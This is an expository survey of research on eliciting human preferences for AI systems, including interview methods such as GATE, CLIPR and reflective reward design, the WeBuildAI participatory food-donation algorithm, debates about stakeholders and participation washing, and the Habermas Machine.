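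Suppose an interview's score is the number of minutes it takes of the resident's time plus the percentage of predictions it leaves wrong, so a lower score is better. A five-minute interview with 20% of predictions wrong scores 25, and a thirty-minute interview with 10% wrong scores 40, so the short one is better. If errors matter four times as much, the scores are 85 and 70, and the long one is better. A designer might therefore choose the short interview for music and the long one for medical care. The formula covers only the person being interviewed, so it would include the resident's daughter only if the robot interviewed her too.

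In GATE, the language model can ask three kinds of question. It can ask the person to judge a concrete case it has invented, such as an imaginary article about fusion cuisine. It can ask a yes-or-no question about a general preference, such as whether she enjoys reading about health. Or it can ask an open question, such as what her hobbies are and why they appeal to her. Open questions can draw out the most information, but they may be too broad or too hard to answer.

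People could answer these questions at any length. The model asked one participant whether, if a shop was closed, it would be ethical to steal a loaf of bread that you could afford. The participant said no, because you would damage the shop to get it. A bare "no" would have settled only that case, but the reason also applies to other break-ins.

### The GATE experiment

Li and colleagues recruited 388 people and gave each of them five minutes with one method to convey their views in one of three domains: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that also ran the interviews, then used each person's responses to predict how they would judge new cases, and the participants judged the same cases themselves.

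GPT-4 predicted the probability that a person would say yes. If it predicted 0.8, it scored 0.8 when they said yes and 0.2 when they said no. One measure of success was how much this score had risen by the end of the session. The other also took account of how quickly it rose.

The interviews did better than user-written prompts in 6 of 10 settings on the first measure and 7 of 10 on the second. Yes-or-no questions did better than prompts in all three domains. For articles, the interviews did significantly better than either method of labelling examples, especially when the questions were open-ended. People generally found interviews no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so.

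In the moral domain, however, no kind of question did significantly better than prompts. With about 30 people per method, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the evidence for interviews was weakest in the domain closer to values than to tastes.

In the email domain, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the prompts than with no information about the person. This may have been chance, but some participants also broke rules they had stated earlier. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted "user@domain.edu". Li and colleagues score predictions against the later verdict, which rests on a normative but reasonable assumption here that people's judgement of a case is a better guide to their preferences than their general rule.

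An interviewer could have exposed the conflict by showing this participant a .edu address. In the email domain, questions about invented cases were the only kind that did significantly better than no information. People who wrote prompts tended to overestimate how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their coverage of their tastes in articles at 5.3 on average before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For their views on stealing bread, the average rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

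Questions might also push people towards particular answers. To check, Li and colleagues compared how many people said yes to each test case after an interview with how many did so after writing a prompt, and found no sign of a shift. But comparing totals would miss changes that cancel out, and writing a prompt may itself change what someone thinks. The check is only weak evidence that interviews don't change people's preferences.

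Because testing on people is slow, Li and colleagues also tried using GPT-4 to play invented characters instead. They gave it a short biography for the article domain, a formal pattern for email addresses, and an ethical outlook for moral reasoning about stealing bread, such as "You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics." The methods that worked best on these characters generally also worked best on people for articles and emails, but not for moral reasoning, perhaps because a one-line description leaves out too much of how a real person thinks about theft.

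GATE also allowed only a limited dialogue. Li and colleagues told participants not to ask the chatbot questions, because it could not respond. Participants could decline a question or explain their answers, but they never learned what the model had inferred about them, so they could not correct any mistakes.

### Reflective dialogue

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system that tells people what it has concluded. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) gives a revised account of the same experiments. The researchers designed the conversation to help people who are still forming their preferences.

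The main example is a simulated farmer that moves around a grid of apples and rubbish. The farmer owns one of the grid's four orchards, and three neighbours own the others. It earns a reward for picking apples and nothing for collecting rubbish. If someone wants the farmer to gather apples while respecting its neighbours, the conversation has to establish what she means by respect.

The system starts with more than a thousand recordings of the farmer's movements. It groups similar recordings and shows the participant the most typical one from each group, so that a handful of examples covers a wide range of behaviour. For each one, she says whether the farmer acted respectfully and explains why in one to three sentences.

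A language model then guesses at her reasons. It might tell her that she seems to care whether the farmer stays in its own orchard, and suggest that she also consider whether it picks up rubbish or steals apples. She says whether the guess is right and whether the suggestions matter to her. If the exchange changes her mind, she can explain the first examples again.

Next, the system looks for recordings that it cannot yet classify. For each recording τ, the model calculates the probability p(1|τ) that she would call it respectful and the probability p(0|τ) that she would call it disrespectful. Its uncertainty is

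U(τ) = 1 − |p(1|τ) − p(0|τ)|.

Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.02, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9. The system asks her about the most uncertain recording, adds her explanation to the transcript, and repeats this until its uncertainty about every recording is below a set threshold.

The language model can use the transcript to judge new recordings, giving a reward of 1 if she would probably call the behaviour respectful and 0 if not. Blair and colleagues call this a verbal reward model. They tested only its judgements, but an engineer could use it to train the farmer.

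### What people meant by respect

Blair and colleagues tried the orchard example on 21 people from the University of Waterloo. To save time, they allowed each person at most one return to the first examples and one uncertain case. Everyone then labelled the same 50 recordings.

Between them, the participants considered 12 features of the farmer's behaviour. One considered only whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard, three used seven features each, and only two participants used the same set. Some thought it acceptable to enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had trespassed first. Some wanted the farmer to pick up rubbish before eating an apple. Like the rule that residents take turns to choose the music, these conditions depend on what happened earlier. A verbal reward model can take them into account because it receives the whole recording.

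A small neural network trained on everyone's labels, 630 in total, predicted individual verdicts no better than chance. Networks trained separately on each person's 30 labels did somewhat better, which suggests that people meant different things by "respect".

In interviews afterwards, several participants said their idea of respect had changed during the session, sometimes because of an example and sometimes because of the model's suggestions. They all judged as onlookers, and the neighbours were software, so the study could not show what counts as respect to someone who is losing apples.

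### Whether reflection improved the predictions

In a second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when each choice would harm different people or animals. In both studies, Blair and colleagues compared the full system with a version that received people's explanations of examples but left out the reflective exchange. They also trained neural networks on 30 labels from each participant.

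| Method | Respect in the orchard | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The table gives the share of verdicts that each method predicted correctly. The orchard figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful recordings, so guessing scores about 50%. Reflection added 9 percentage points in the orchard and 12 in the car dilemmas. The car figure is very uncertain because it comes from only nine people, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

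It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from reflection, because the 2024 and 2025 accounts describe the simpler version differently. In the 2025 account, it used both typical and uncertain examples. In the 2024 account, it used only what people had said about the first examples, so it may have done worse partly because it had less information. The two accounts also name different language models, although their main results are identical.

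Participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, which may also explain part of the gain. If the model's suggestions had changed someone's idea of respect, her first explanations would be a poor guide to her later labels. The reflective version could then do better because it had recorded a change it helped to cause, without understanding her original view any better. But only 7 of the 21 people in the orchard study and 1 of the 9 in the car study explained the first examples again, so this probably doesn't account for all of the gain.

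A network trained on 30 of a person's own labels also did well in the car dilemmas. It was right 79% of the time, well ahead of the dialogue. The dialogue needed only six examples, but it took people 18 minutes on average. They labelled 50 dilemmas in 12 minutes, so labelling 30 would have taken about seven minutes. One participant admitted to deciding several hard cases on "vibes", which labels can capture but a discussion of reasons may miss.

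In the orchard case, dialogue did better than labelling, though it took 16 minutes and 30 labels would have taken about eight. The difference may come from the networks' inputs. In the car study, the network received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers, so someone had already decided which facts might matter. A network that had to learn from pictures of the dilemmas scored only 67%. Conversation therefore seems most useful when nobody has worked out what a person's judgements depend on, as with the resident and her telephone.

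### Choosing the most informative question

Li and colleagues left the choice of question to GPT-4, with an instruction to ask whatever would reveal the most. Statisticians have a more exact method called Bayesian experimental design. It assigns a probability to each thing the person might want, and picks the question that should reduce the uncertainty most. If θ stands for her preferences, q for the question and y for her answer, the expected information gain is

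EIG(q) = H[θ] − E_y H[θ | y, q].

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and E_y averages over the answers she might give. If the robot assigns equal probability to the three explanations for the resident's departures, its uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it asks whether she dislikes the music, "yes" would leave no uncertainty, and "no" would leave one bit of uncertainty between the other two explanations. The expected gain is 1.58 − ⅔ × 1, or about 0.92 bits. Asking her to choose between the music, the crowd and the telephone would gain the full 1.58 bits, provided she answers truthfully.

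*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) combined this method with a language model in a system called OPEN. To learn someone's taste in news, GPT-4 first listed ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science. A statistical model tracked how much weight the person might give each feature, assuming that she usually, but not always, chooses the option she prefers. The system then picked the comparison between two kinds of article that would be most informative about those weights, and GPT-4 put it into ordinary language.

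About 40 people tried each version of the system for five minutes and then chose one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs. OPEN predicted their choices better than the version in which GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions. One person who used the GPT-4 version complained that it ignored much of what they said, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. OPEN's predictions were worse too when it used only a ranking. Someone may know that she prefers science to sport but be unable to say how much sport she would accept for a better article. A series of comparisons can estimate this.

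However, OPEN could not add an eleventh feature during the conversation, and the measure of information gain has a similar limitation. It gives no value to asking the resident whether she would like the music quieter, because none of the three explanations concerns volume, even though her answer might bring up something the designers had missed.

### Which answers are worth pursuing

The number of bits in an answer is also a poor measure of its importance. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Each answer may be worth one bit, but only the answer about relocation is much use to the recruiter. If an interviewer knows what decision the answers will inform, it can value a question by how much the answer would improve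 that decision. In an open interview, there may be no such decision, and the candidate may mention something nobody anticipated, such as having worked at NASA.

The interviewer has to judge which subjects to follow up, and De Lima and Yang found that language models disagree about this. They gave 142 short arguments from a collection of debating points to 11 models, and asked whether each argument contained information worth pursuing for each of 71 topics. Most pairs of models agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.6.

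The models agreed on obvious matches. All of them gave a high score to an argument about multi-party systems when the topic was whether to adopt such a system. When the topic was whether to oppose collectivism, two of the Llama models and the Gemma model scored the same argument close to 1, while three Qwen models scored it at or near 0. The test used debating points, not real interviews, but it suggests that if a care home replaced its robot's language model, the robot might pursue different subjects with the same residents.

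### Training a model to ask

Engineers can also train a model to ask better questions, but they need examples of good ones. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) produced such examples at Google in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*. They took a written profile of someone's taste in films and had a language model sort its contents from general to specific and write matching questions. Then they deleted the facts step by step, starting with the most specific. Each deletion gave one training example, in which the model is given the remaining profile and has to ask the question that would restore the missing fact.

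If a profile lists action films, historical epics and Steven Spielberg, deleting Spielberg teaches the model to ask about directors once it knows which genres the person likes. After the last deletion the profile is empty, so the model learns to ask about genres first. Montazeralghaem and colleagues found that training helped the model recover the profiles and move from general questions to specific ones.

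A language model, rather than a real person, answered these questions from a profile or replied that it didn't know. Another model had written the profiles from people's film ratings, so the questioner was learning to recover preferences that the ratings had already revealed. A real viewer might explain that she picks films her grandson can follow, but the questioner's training included no examples of questions that bring out information missing from the profile.

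### Turning a conversation into rules

In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) base their questions on the decisions a machine will have to make. Their system, CLIPR, starts with sample requests, such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", and the options available for each, but not the user's preferences among them. A language model works out how the options differ, for instance in temperature or sweetness, and asks about any difference the conversation has not yet covered. It then condenses the answers into numbered rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."

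People can read such rules and object to them, whereas a transcript gives them little idea of what the system has concluded. In a study with 30 participants, 96.7% agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. CLIPR chose the preferred option in 84.0% of familiar kinds of situation, compared with 69.5% for GATE. In unfamiliar kinds, they performed almost equally well, at 87.3% and 85.3%. Rules learned with one language model often worked with another, so switching models does not always require a new interview.

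After the interview, CLIPR tracks how often the user accepts its choices. If the rate falls unusually far, the system may ask another question and revise its rules, but it keeps the revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on recent decisions. In a test where a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, this check blocked 25 of 33 revisions.

The same check could delay a revision that the user needs. If the resident's daughter started calling at seven instead of four, recent afternoons from before the change would count against the new rule. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable while the system is in use, and they held them fixed in their study, so the study does not show how well CLIPR works when a user's preferences change.

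### How clarifying questions affect later judgement

CLIPR relies on users to notice its mistakes, but answering questions may make them less likely to notice. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 180 people. Each participant consulted an assistant about three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half received a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers.

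For each participant, one recommendation met all the stated requirements and two each broke one. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant could ask whether they would rather install it themselves, then recommend a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
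| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Recommendations that users asked to change because of a personal preference | 19% | 11% |

People who answered the questions felt better understood, were more satisfied, and less often had to ask for something more to their taste. They also felt less need to double-check the recommendations, although they reported no more trust in the assistant than people who hadn't answered questions. They were more likely to accept recommendations, but the increase was about as large for faulty recommendations as for correct ones, so the questions didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

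Participants caught mistakes less often in the parts of a decision that the assistant had asked about. They pointed out 23% of the mistakes in those parts, compared with 37% of the mistakes elsewhere. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations, but their experiment cannot distinguish between them. People may feel that answering a question settles that part of the task. Or they may read a recommendation less closely because it visibly follows their own choice and so seems well considered. The decisions in the experiment were hypothetical, and people may check more carefully when their own money or home is at stake.

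If the effect also occurs in real use, it is a problem for any system that treats agreement as evidence of what people want. Suppose the robot asks the resident whether she prefers jazz or a brass band, she chooses jazz, and the robot proposes jazz at four. She may say yes because she chose jazz, and the robot then records that four o'clock suits her. She may not notice that she agreed to the wrong time until the telephone rings.

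## WeBuildAI: food donation rules made with the people they affect

An interview can help a machine learn what one person wants, but many decisions affect several people who want different things. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes work on such a decision with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food. Over a year, people connected with the charity helped build a program that recommends where each donation should go.

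When a shop or canteen has food that will soon expire, it rings the charity. A dispatcher there finds an organisation that can use the food, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it over. Each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations on a busy day, so dispatchers are tempted to ring an organisation that accepted food recently. In practice, 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

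The charity wanted to distribute food more fairly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers. How much extra driving a fairer distribution is worth is a value judgment, so Lee and colleagues asked the people who donate, deliver, receive and allocate the food.

### Who took part

The charity emailed its contact list, and the researchers answered replies in the order they arrived while checking that the group was reasonably varied. They recruited 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Eight of the 23 left after the early sessions because their jobs or schedules changed. All but one of the people were white, which Lee and colleagues say reflects the city's volunteers and charity workers.

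The people who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons, and Lee and colleagues thought they knew too little about how food rescue works to weigh its effects on everyone else. Staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. (One recipient was an animal shelter, whose residents need someone to speak for them in any case.)

Privacy was a real reason to leave out pantry clients, but their limited knowledge of the process was a less convincing one. The other participants also knew only their own part of the process, and the sessions taught them about the rest. Clients may also know things that pantry staff do not, such as how much of the food is useless without an oven. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in a later version, with some teaching beforehand.

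### From choices to a model of each person's judgement

The researchers first listed factors that might matter, drawing on earlier interviews with people connected with the charity. They kept the factors that came up most often and for which they had reliable data. The final eight were travel time, the number of people an organisation serves, local access to fresh food, local income, the local poverty rate, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations, and whether the food was a common type such as bread.

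In the first session, each participant saw 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one should get the donation. A program then estimated how much weight the participant gave to each factor. If x is the list of facts about a recipient and β is the participant's list of weights, the recipient's score is β·x, each fact multiplied by its weight and added up. The model allows for random variation in people's choices, so the probability that the participant prefers x to y is

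P(x over y) = Φ(β·x − β·y),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This version of the formula follows Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of the project's researchers, which fixes the amount of random variation.

Suppose a volunteer's weights are −0.04 for each minute of driving and 0.03 for each percentage point of poverty. A pantry 10 minutes away in an area with 10% poverty scores −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1. One 25 minutes away in an area with 50% poverty scores −1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5. The difference is 0.6, so the model predicts that the volunteer will choose the farther pantry about 73% of the time. Like the Boltzmann model, the model treats a person's inconsistencies as random mistakes.

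In the second session, 15 participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor, then tried them on a few pairs. Writing a rule helped some of them notice contradictions. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their models.

Finally, each participant compared the two models without knowing which was which. A researcher went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own choices. This step was the most like a dialogue, because the computer had picked its pairs at random.

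Ten of the 15 people chose the model learned from their comparisons, and five chose the rule they had written. On 50 new pairs, the learned models predicted about 83% of people's choices on average, and the written rules about 78%. But for one volunteer, the learned model predicted only 56% and the written rule 80%. A shelter director chose his written rule even though it was less accurate (76% against 90%), because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

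Accuracy cannot settle whether his choice was right, because the test counted the case-by-case choices as correct. One employee's case-by-case choices gave most weight to practical matters such as travel time, while her written rule favoured poorer areas. She decided that the case-by-case choices better reflected what mattered in practice. Someone else in her position could reasonably have decided that they reflected habits they wanted to change.

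### How the models vote

When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The program combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an organisation m − k points for coming kth out of m. With three organisations, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

Suppose a donation could go to a nearby pantry, a hillside pantry in a poorer area, or a shelter that has waited a long time. A staff member, a volunteer and a recipient organisation each have their own model.

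| | Staff model | Volunteer model | Recipient model | Total with equal weights | Total with staff counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | **5** |
| Hillside pantry | 0 | 2 | 2 | **4** | 4 |
| Shelter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With equal weights, the food goes to the hillside pantry. If the staff model counts twice, the food goes to the nearby pantry, although nobody has changed their mind. The result switches once the staff model counts for more than 1.5 votes.

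The result also depends on which options are available. If the staff model counts for 1.8 votes and all three options are open, the nearby pantry wins by 4.6 points to 4. If the shelter is closed, only two options remain and first place is worth one point, so the hillside pantry wins by 2 to 1.8.

Lee and colleagues asked the participants how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought this should depend on the group's role. On average, they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Thirteen of 15 gave the staff the most, because the staff run the service and see all of it. With the weights for staff, recipient organisations and volunteers, the nearby pantry in the example gets 111 points, the hillside pantry 86 and the shelter 70.

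The program divided each group's share equally among its members. Since there were only three staff, each staff member's model counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's and eight times as much as a donor's. The people who ate the food had no votes of their own.

Procaccia explains that the Borda rule suits this task because it tolerates errors in the models. If two organisations' scores are far enough apart, random mistakes in individual rankings are unlikely to reverse their order. This doesn't help if all the models make the same mistake. One employee pointed out that a computer will never know which recipient loves peaches and makes pies from them. No model could take that into account, so adding more models would not correct the omission.

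The program shows a dispatcher the top twelve organisations, with their scores and how each group ranked them. The dispatcher makes the final choice and can, for example, send peaches to an organisation that makes pies. Nearly all the participants were glad that a person would still decide.

### Results on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished program on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

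| | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The program spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers did and sent more of it to poorer areas, without making trips longer. On the Gini index, where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all, the dispatchers' allocations scored 68 and the program's scored 42.

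Choosing recipients at random scored 32, so a program can spread donations more evenly than busy dispatchers do without using anyone's values. But the participants' program also favoured poorer areas, which random choice does not. Lee and colleagues did not compare the participants' program with one that the staff or the researchers designed alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from involving the other groups.

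The test was also a simulation. It excluded organisations that were closed or could not take the food, but not ones that would have turned it down that day for another reason. For example, a dispatcher may have picked a farther pantry because the nearest one had a full fridge.

### What participation did for trust

All the participants interviewed said that involving several groups made them see the program and the charity as fairer and more trustworthy. Eight felt more positive or sympathetic towards the charity, some because they had found the decisions hard to make themselves.

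This is weak evidence that participation causes trust. The participants had volunteered, there was no comparison group, and the people who questioned them about the program had built it. One donor said he trusted the result because he had got to know and trust the researchers, a reason that would not apply to the many people who never meet them.

Participation can also reduce people's trust in an organisation. One volunteer saw that the staff put less weight on poverty, income and access to food than she did. She still thought the program was fair, but she lost some trust in the charity because she concluded that its principles differed from hers.

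The staff had assumed that volunteers mainly wanted short drives, but some volunteers' models gave as much weight to need as to distance. One employee suggested that the charity had been hearing mostly from people who complained. Watching the volunteers might have misled the staff in the same way, because a volunteer who turns down a long trip may just be busy that evening.

### Interviews, workshops and stories

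Pairwise choices show how people trade one factor against another, but only for factors already included in the comparison. Interviews can identify which factors to include, and Lee and colleagues used them for this. Someone then has to turn what people say into numbers, and considerations without good data tend to drop out. Interviews by a language model can also identify factors, but someone still has to turn the answers into numbers.

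In a workshop, people can also respond to each other. Five of the participants met for an hour to compare their models and discuss whether everyone's opinion should count equally. A group can notice that two people mean different things by "need", which might not come up in separate interviews. But in a group, a pantry worker may not want to contradict the charity that supplies the food. Choosing privately between two imaginary pantries carries less risk.

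Workshops can include people with no connection to a particular system. *When values are in dispute* (2025), an article from the European Commission's research service, describes structured conversations with citizens about wearable sensors, automated vehicles and AI in government. The citizens discussed the promises made for each technology and the way of life it would encourage. People can use such a conversation to question whether a technology is worth having, but it gives an engineer little help in choosing weights.

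Designers can use stories to ask people about technology that does not exist yet. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, wrote an unfinished story about two parents who order a robot nanny for their baby, and asked people to complete it. The parents can choose the robot's personality, skin colour and gender, with their friends' choices as a starting point. Liao and Muller tried such stories with six volunteers and a small group. They found that interviews about the story worked well for learning why people made their choices, including which values they put first and where those values conflicted.

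People's choices in a story have no consequences for them, so they may differ from what the same people would do with a real baby and a real bill. The parents in the story also go to the "Bot Store" as a matter of course, which makes people less likely to suggest hiring a human nanny. Liao and Muller describe other versions that address this, including one based on street theatre in which passers-by rewrite the plot.

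### Who counts as a stakeholder

Liao and Muller draw on value sensitive design, an approach that the computer scientist Batya Friedman introduced in 1996. Designers who use it ask which values are at stake and whose they are, study how the people involved understand and rank those values, and examine how different designs would help or hinder them. Friedman and a colleague recommended twelve values for designers to consider, such as privacy and autonomy. Critics replied that the list had a Western, liberal bias.

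The approach distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, whom it affects in other ways. In the food program, the dispatcher is a direct stakeholder and a family that eats at the shelter is an indirect one. The distinction helps designers consider people other than the users. But almost anyone could be an indirect stakeholder in a widely used system, so designers also choose "key" stakeholders, largely at their own discretion.

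Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, argue that this definition includes some of the wrong people and excludes some of the right ones. They imagine a program that helps judges by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a private prison earns more if the program leads judges to send more people to prison. The program therefore affects him, so under the definition its designers should value his perspective.

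Suppose voters have elected an alien on a distant planet to make their laws. The program cannot affect the alien, so under the definition the alien is not a stakeholder, even though it was elected to decide this kind of question. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that the definition leaves out legitimacy.

They test two fixes. The first counts only people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. They say this excludes the prison owner, who is not a client, and includes the alien. The second keeps the original definition but gives priority to marginalised groups, so a defendant from a racial minority comes before the prison owner.

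The first repair is weaker than it looks, because if the prison owner paid for the program, he would have a contract and would count again. The conclusion that he has no moral claim also depends on a premise that Ajmani and colleagues simply assume. The alien's election gives it authority over the program, which is different from the program owing it something. It may be clearer to separate the right to be heard as someone affected from the right to decide.

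The second repair would change the food project considerably. The people who rely on the pantries would have the strongest claim to take part, and supermarkets might have the weakest. Lee and colleagues did give donors a vote, though it counted for only 11% of the total.

Whoever holds the contact list strongly influences who takes part. The charity could not email pantries it didn't know about, and people who had fallen out with it were less likely to reply. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) observes that research on participation in AI has often focused more on how people take part than on who they are.

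### Consultation without power

Critics use the term "participation washing" for consultation that makes a decision look legitimate without giving people any control over it. *The Right to AI* (2025) says this happens when people have no real power to decide or nobody acts on what they say. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, reports the concern that such exercises can leave the same people in charge or even make their authority look more legitimate. Two of the staff interviewed for *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI laboratories, shared the worry and raised the term themselves.

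*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) applies a similar criticism to San Francisco's public schools, where families rank schools and an algorithm assigns the places. It calls the result "a facade of democracy" because the rankings convey little about what families need and give them no way to challenge how the algorithm works.

Another complaint is that consultation often starts too late. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that organisers tend to ask people for small improvements and take the AI system itself for granted. It proposes that communities set up ways to hold developers to account before development begins.

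Some of this criticism applies to WeBuildAI. The charity already wanted an algorithm, and the researchers chose the factors and the voting rule. When the researchers asked participants for alternatives to the rule, some struggled to think of any. The charity also gained goodwill, which critics would expect if the consultation mainly served the organiser.

However, WeBuildAI gave participants more control than most consultations, in which designers listen and then decide for themselves. Each participant's model went directly into the program, so changing a model could change where the food went. The participants also chose the groups' weights, and most of those who weren't staff willingly gave the staff the largest weight.

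*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* accepts that collecting preferences can build trust where people have fairly equal power and resources, and cites Lee and colleagues' work in support. But a pantry that depends on the charity for food has less power than the charity.

Participation can also give people power of their own. *Power to the People?* (2022) mentions Turkopticon, a tool that low-paid online workers use to evaluate the people who employ them. Lee and colleagues point out that a system can fail when the people it affects have no say in it. Boston, for example, dropped software for setting school start times after the community objected. Its developers had aimed to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things people cared about.

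Lee says on her website that Food Rescue Hero, a software platform for food charities, adopted the WeBuildAI algorithm after the study. In 2024, Food Rescue Hero introduced Suggested Nonprofits, a tool that grew out of research with Lee. 412 Food Rescue uses it. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, the tool removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then ranks the others higher if they are nearby or have not received a donation for a while.

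The description mentions no individual models and no vote. It lists two factors that raise an organisation's ranking, distance and time since the last donation, and the charity's staff gave these the most weight in the study. Local food insecurity, which mattered more to some of the other participants, is not yet included, for the sensible reason that the data has gaps in some areas. If the description is complete, the participants had direct power over a prototype but only indirect influence on the tool that dispatchers use.

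The tool may still have helped. In *People over algorithms*, Ridge reports for Food Rescue Hero that deliveries to the quarter of sites receiving the fewest have doubled since the launch. Part of that rise may have happened anyway, because sites tend to recover after an unusually bad period.

### Participation while a system is in use

The participants in the food project did most of their work before anyone used the program. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often discover what they value only when a system gets something wrong, so they should be able to shape the system while using it. The team asked 12 researchers how they would want to shape the language models they used in their work.

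The participants first kept a diary of cases where a model's answer did not fit the situation. In four workshops of about three hours each, they then discussed why each case mattered and which values were at stake. Each group chose one problem and restated it as a goal. To break the habit of just rewording the prompt, they picked images of how they would like to work with the model, described them with verbs, and sketched an interface.

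One participant had asked a model for advice on protecting interviewees from distress and received the answer that a study of lived experience should include people in the middle of a mental health crisis. Her group decided it wanted a model that would help researchers work carefully with vulnerable people. She compared using a language model to herding goats, because a few answers always wander off. She also sketched a screen that would show the theoretical assumptions behind each answer.

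Other diaries recorded invented sources, overconfident answers, and a list of publications on antislavery movements that was mostly about the United States. The participants proposed maps showing which parts of the world an answer drew on, sliders for balancing values, and a shared library of good prompts. Some thought the right response was to use the model less or not at all. Arzberger and colleagues count this as a form of participation, and a questionnaire about how to improve the model would probably not capture it.

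The study shows what a few people could imagine, but not whether it would work. Arzberger and colleagues recruited the participants through their own academic networks and did not build any of the interfaces. Several participants found it hard to turn a value into a usable control. Arzberger and colleagues also warn that the controls would be for show unless they changed how the model behaved.

Developers also risk handing their own work to users. Some participants did not want to learn to write better prompts, and several said they would not always want to correct the model. Arzberger and colleagues therefore think taking part should be optional and developers should remain responsible for harm.

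All the participants were direct stakeholders. The vulnerable people one group wanted to protect did not attend the workshops. The sliders and maps would be on the researcher's screen.

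## The Habermas Machine: a language model mediating between people who disagree

In the food donation project, each participant's model ranked organisations that already existed. People who disagree about a policy have no existing list of options to rank, so someone first has to write a position they might share. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system of language models that writes such a position and revises it in response to criticism. They named it the Habermas Machine and describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

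### How the machine writes a group statement

Suppose five care-home residents disagree about whether the robot should record their comings and goings. Three are in favour and two are against. With the Habermas Machine, they would spend about 15 minutes on the question:

1. Each resident writes an opinion in private, in 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all five opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
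3. A second, smaller model predicts how each resident would rank the candidates, given what that resident wrote.
4. The program counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats the drafting and voting to produce a few different statements.
5. The residents rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each resident writes a private critique of the winning statement.
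7. The machine drafts revised statements that take account of the critiques. The residents rank these, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The model in the third step is a reward model, trained on the rankings of earlier participants. It scores each statement for each person, and its only information about the person is what they have written. The scores are then turned into predicted choices with the Boltzmann model, with β at 1. If a resident's scores for two statements are 1.2 and 0.2, the predicted probability that she prefers the first is about 73%.

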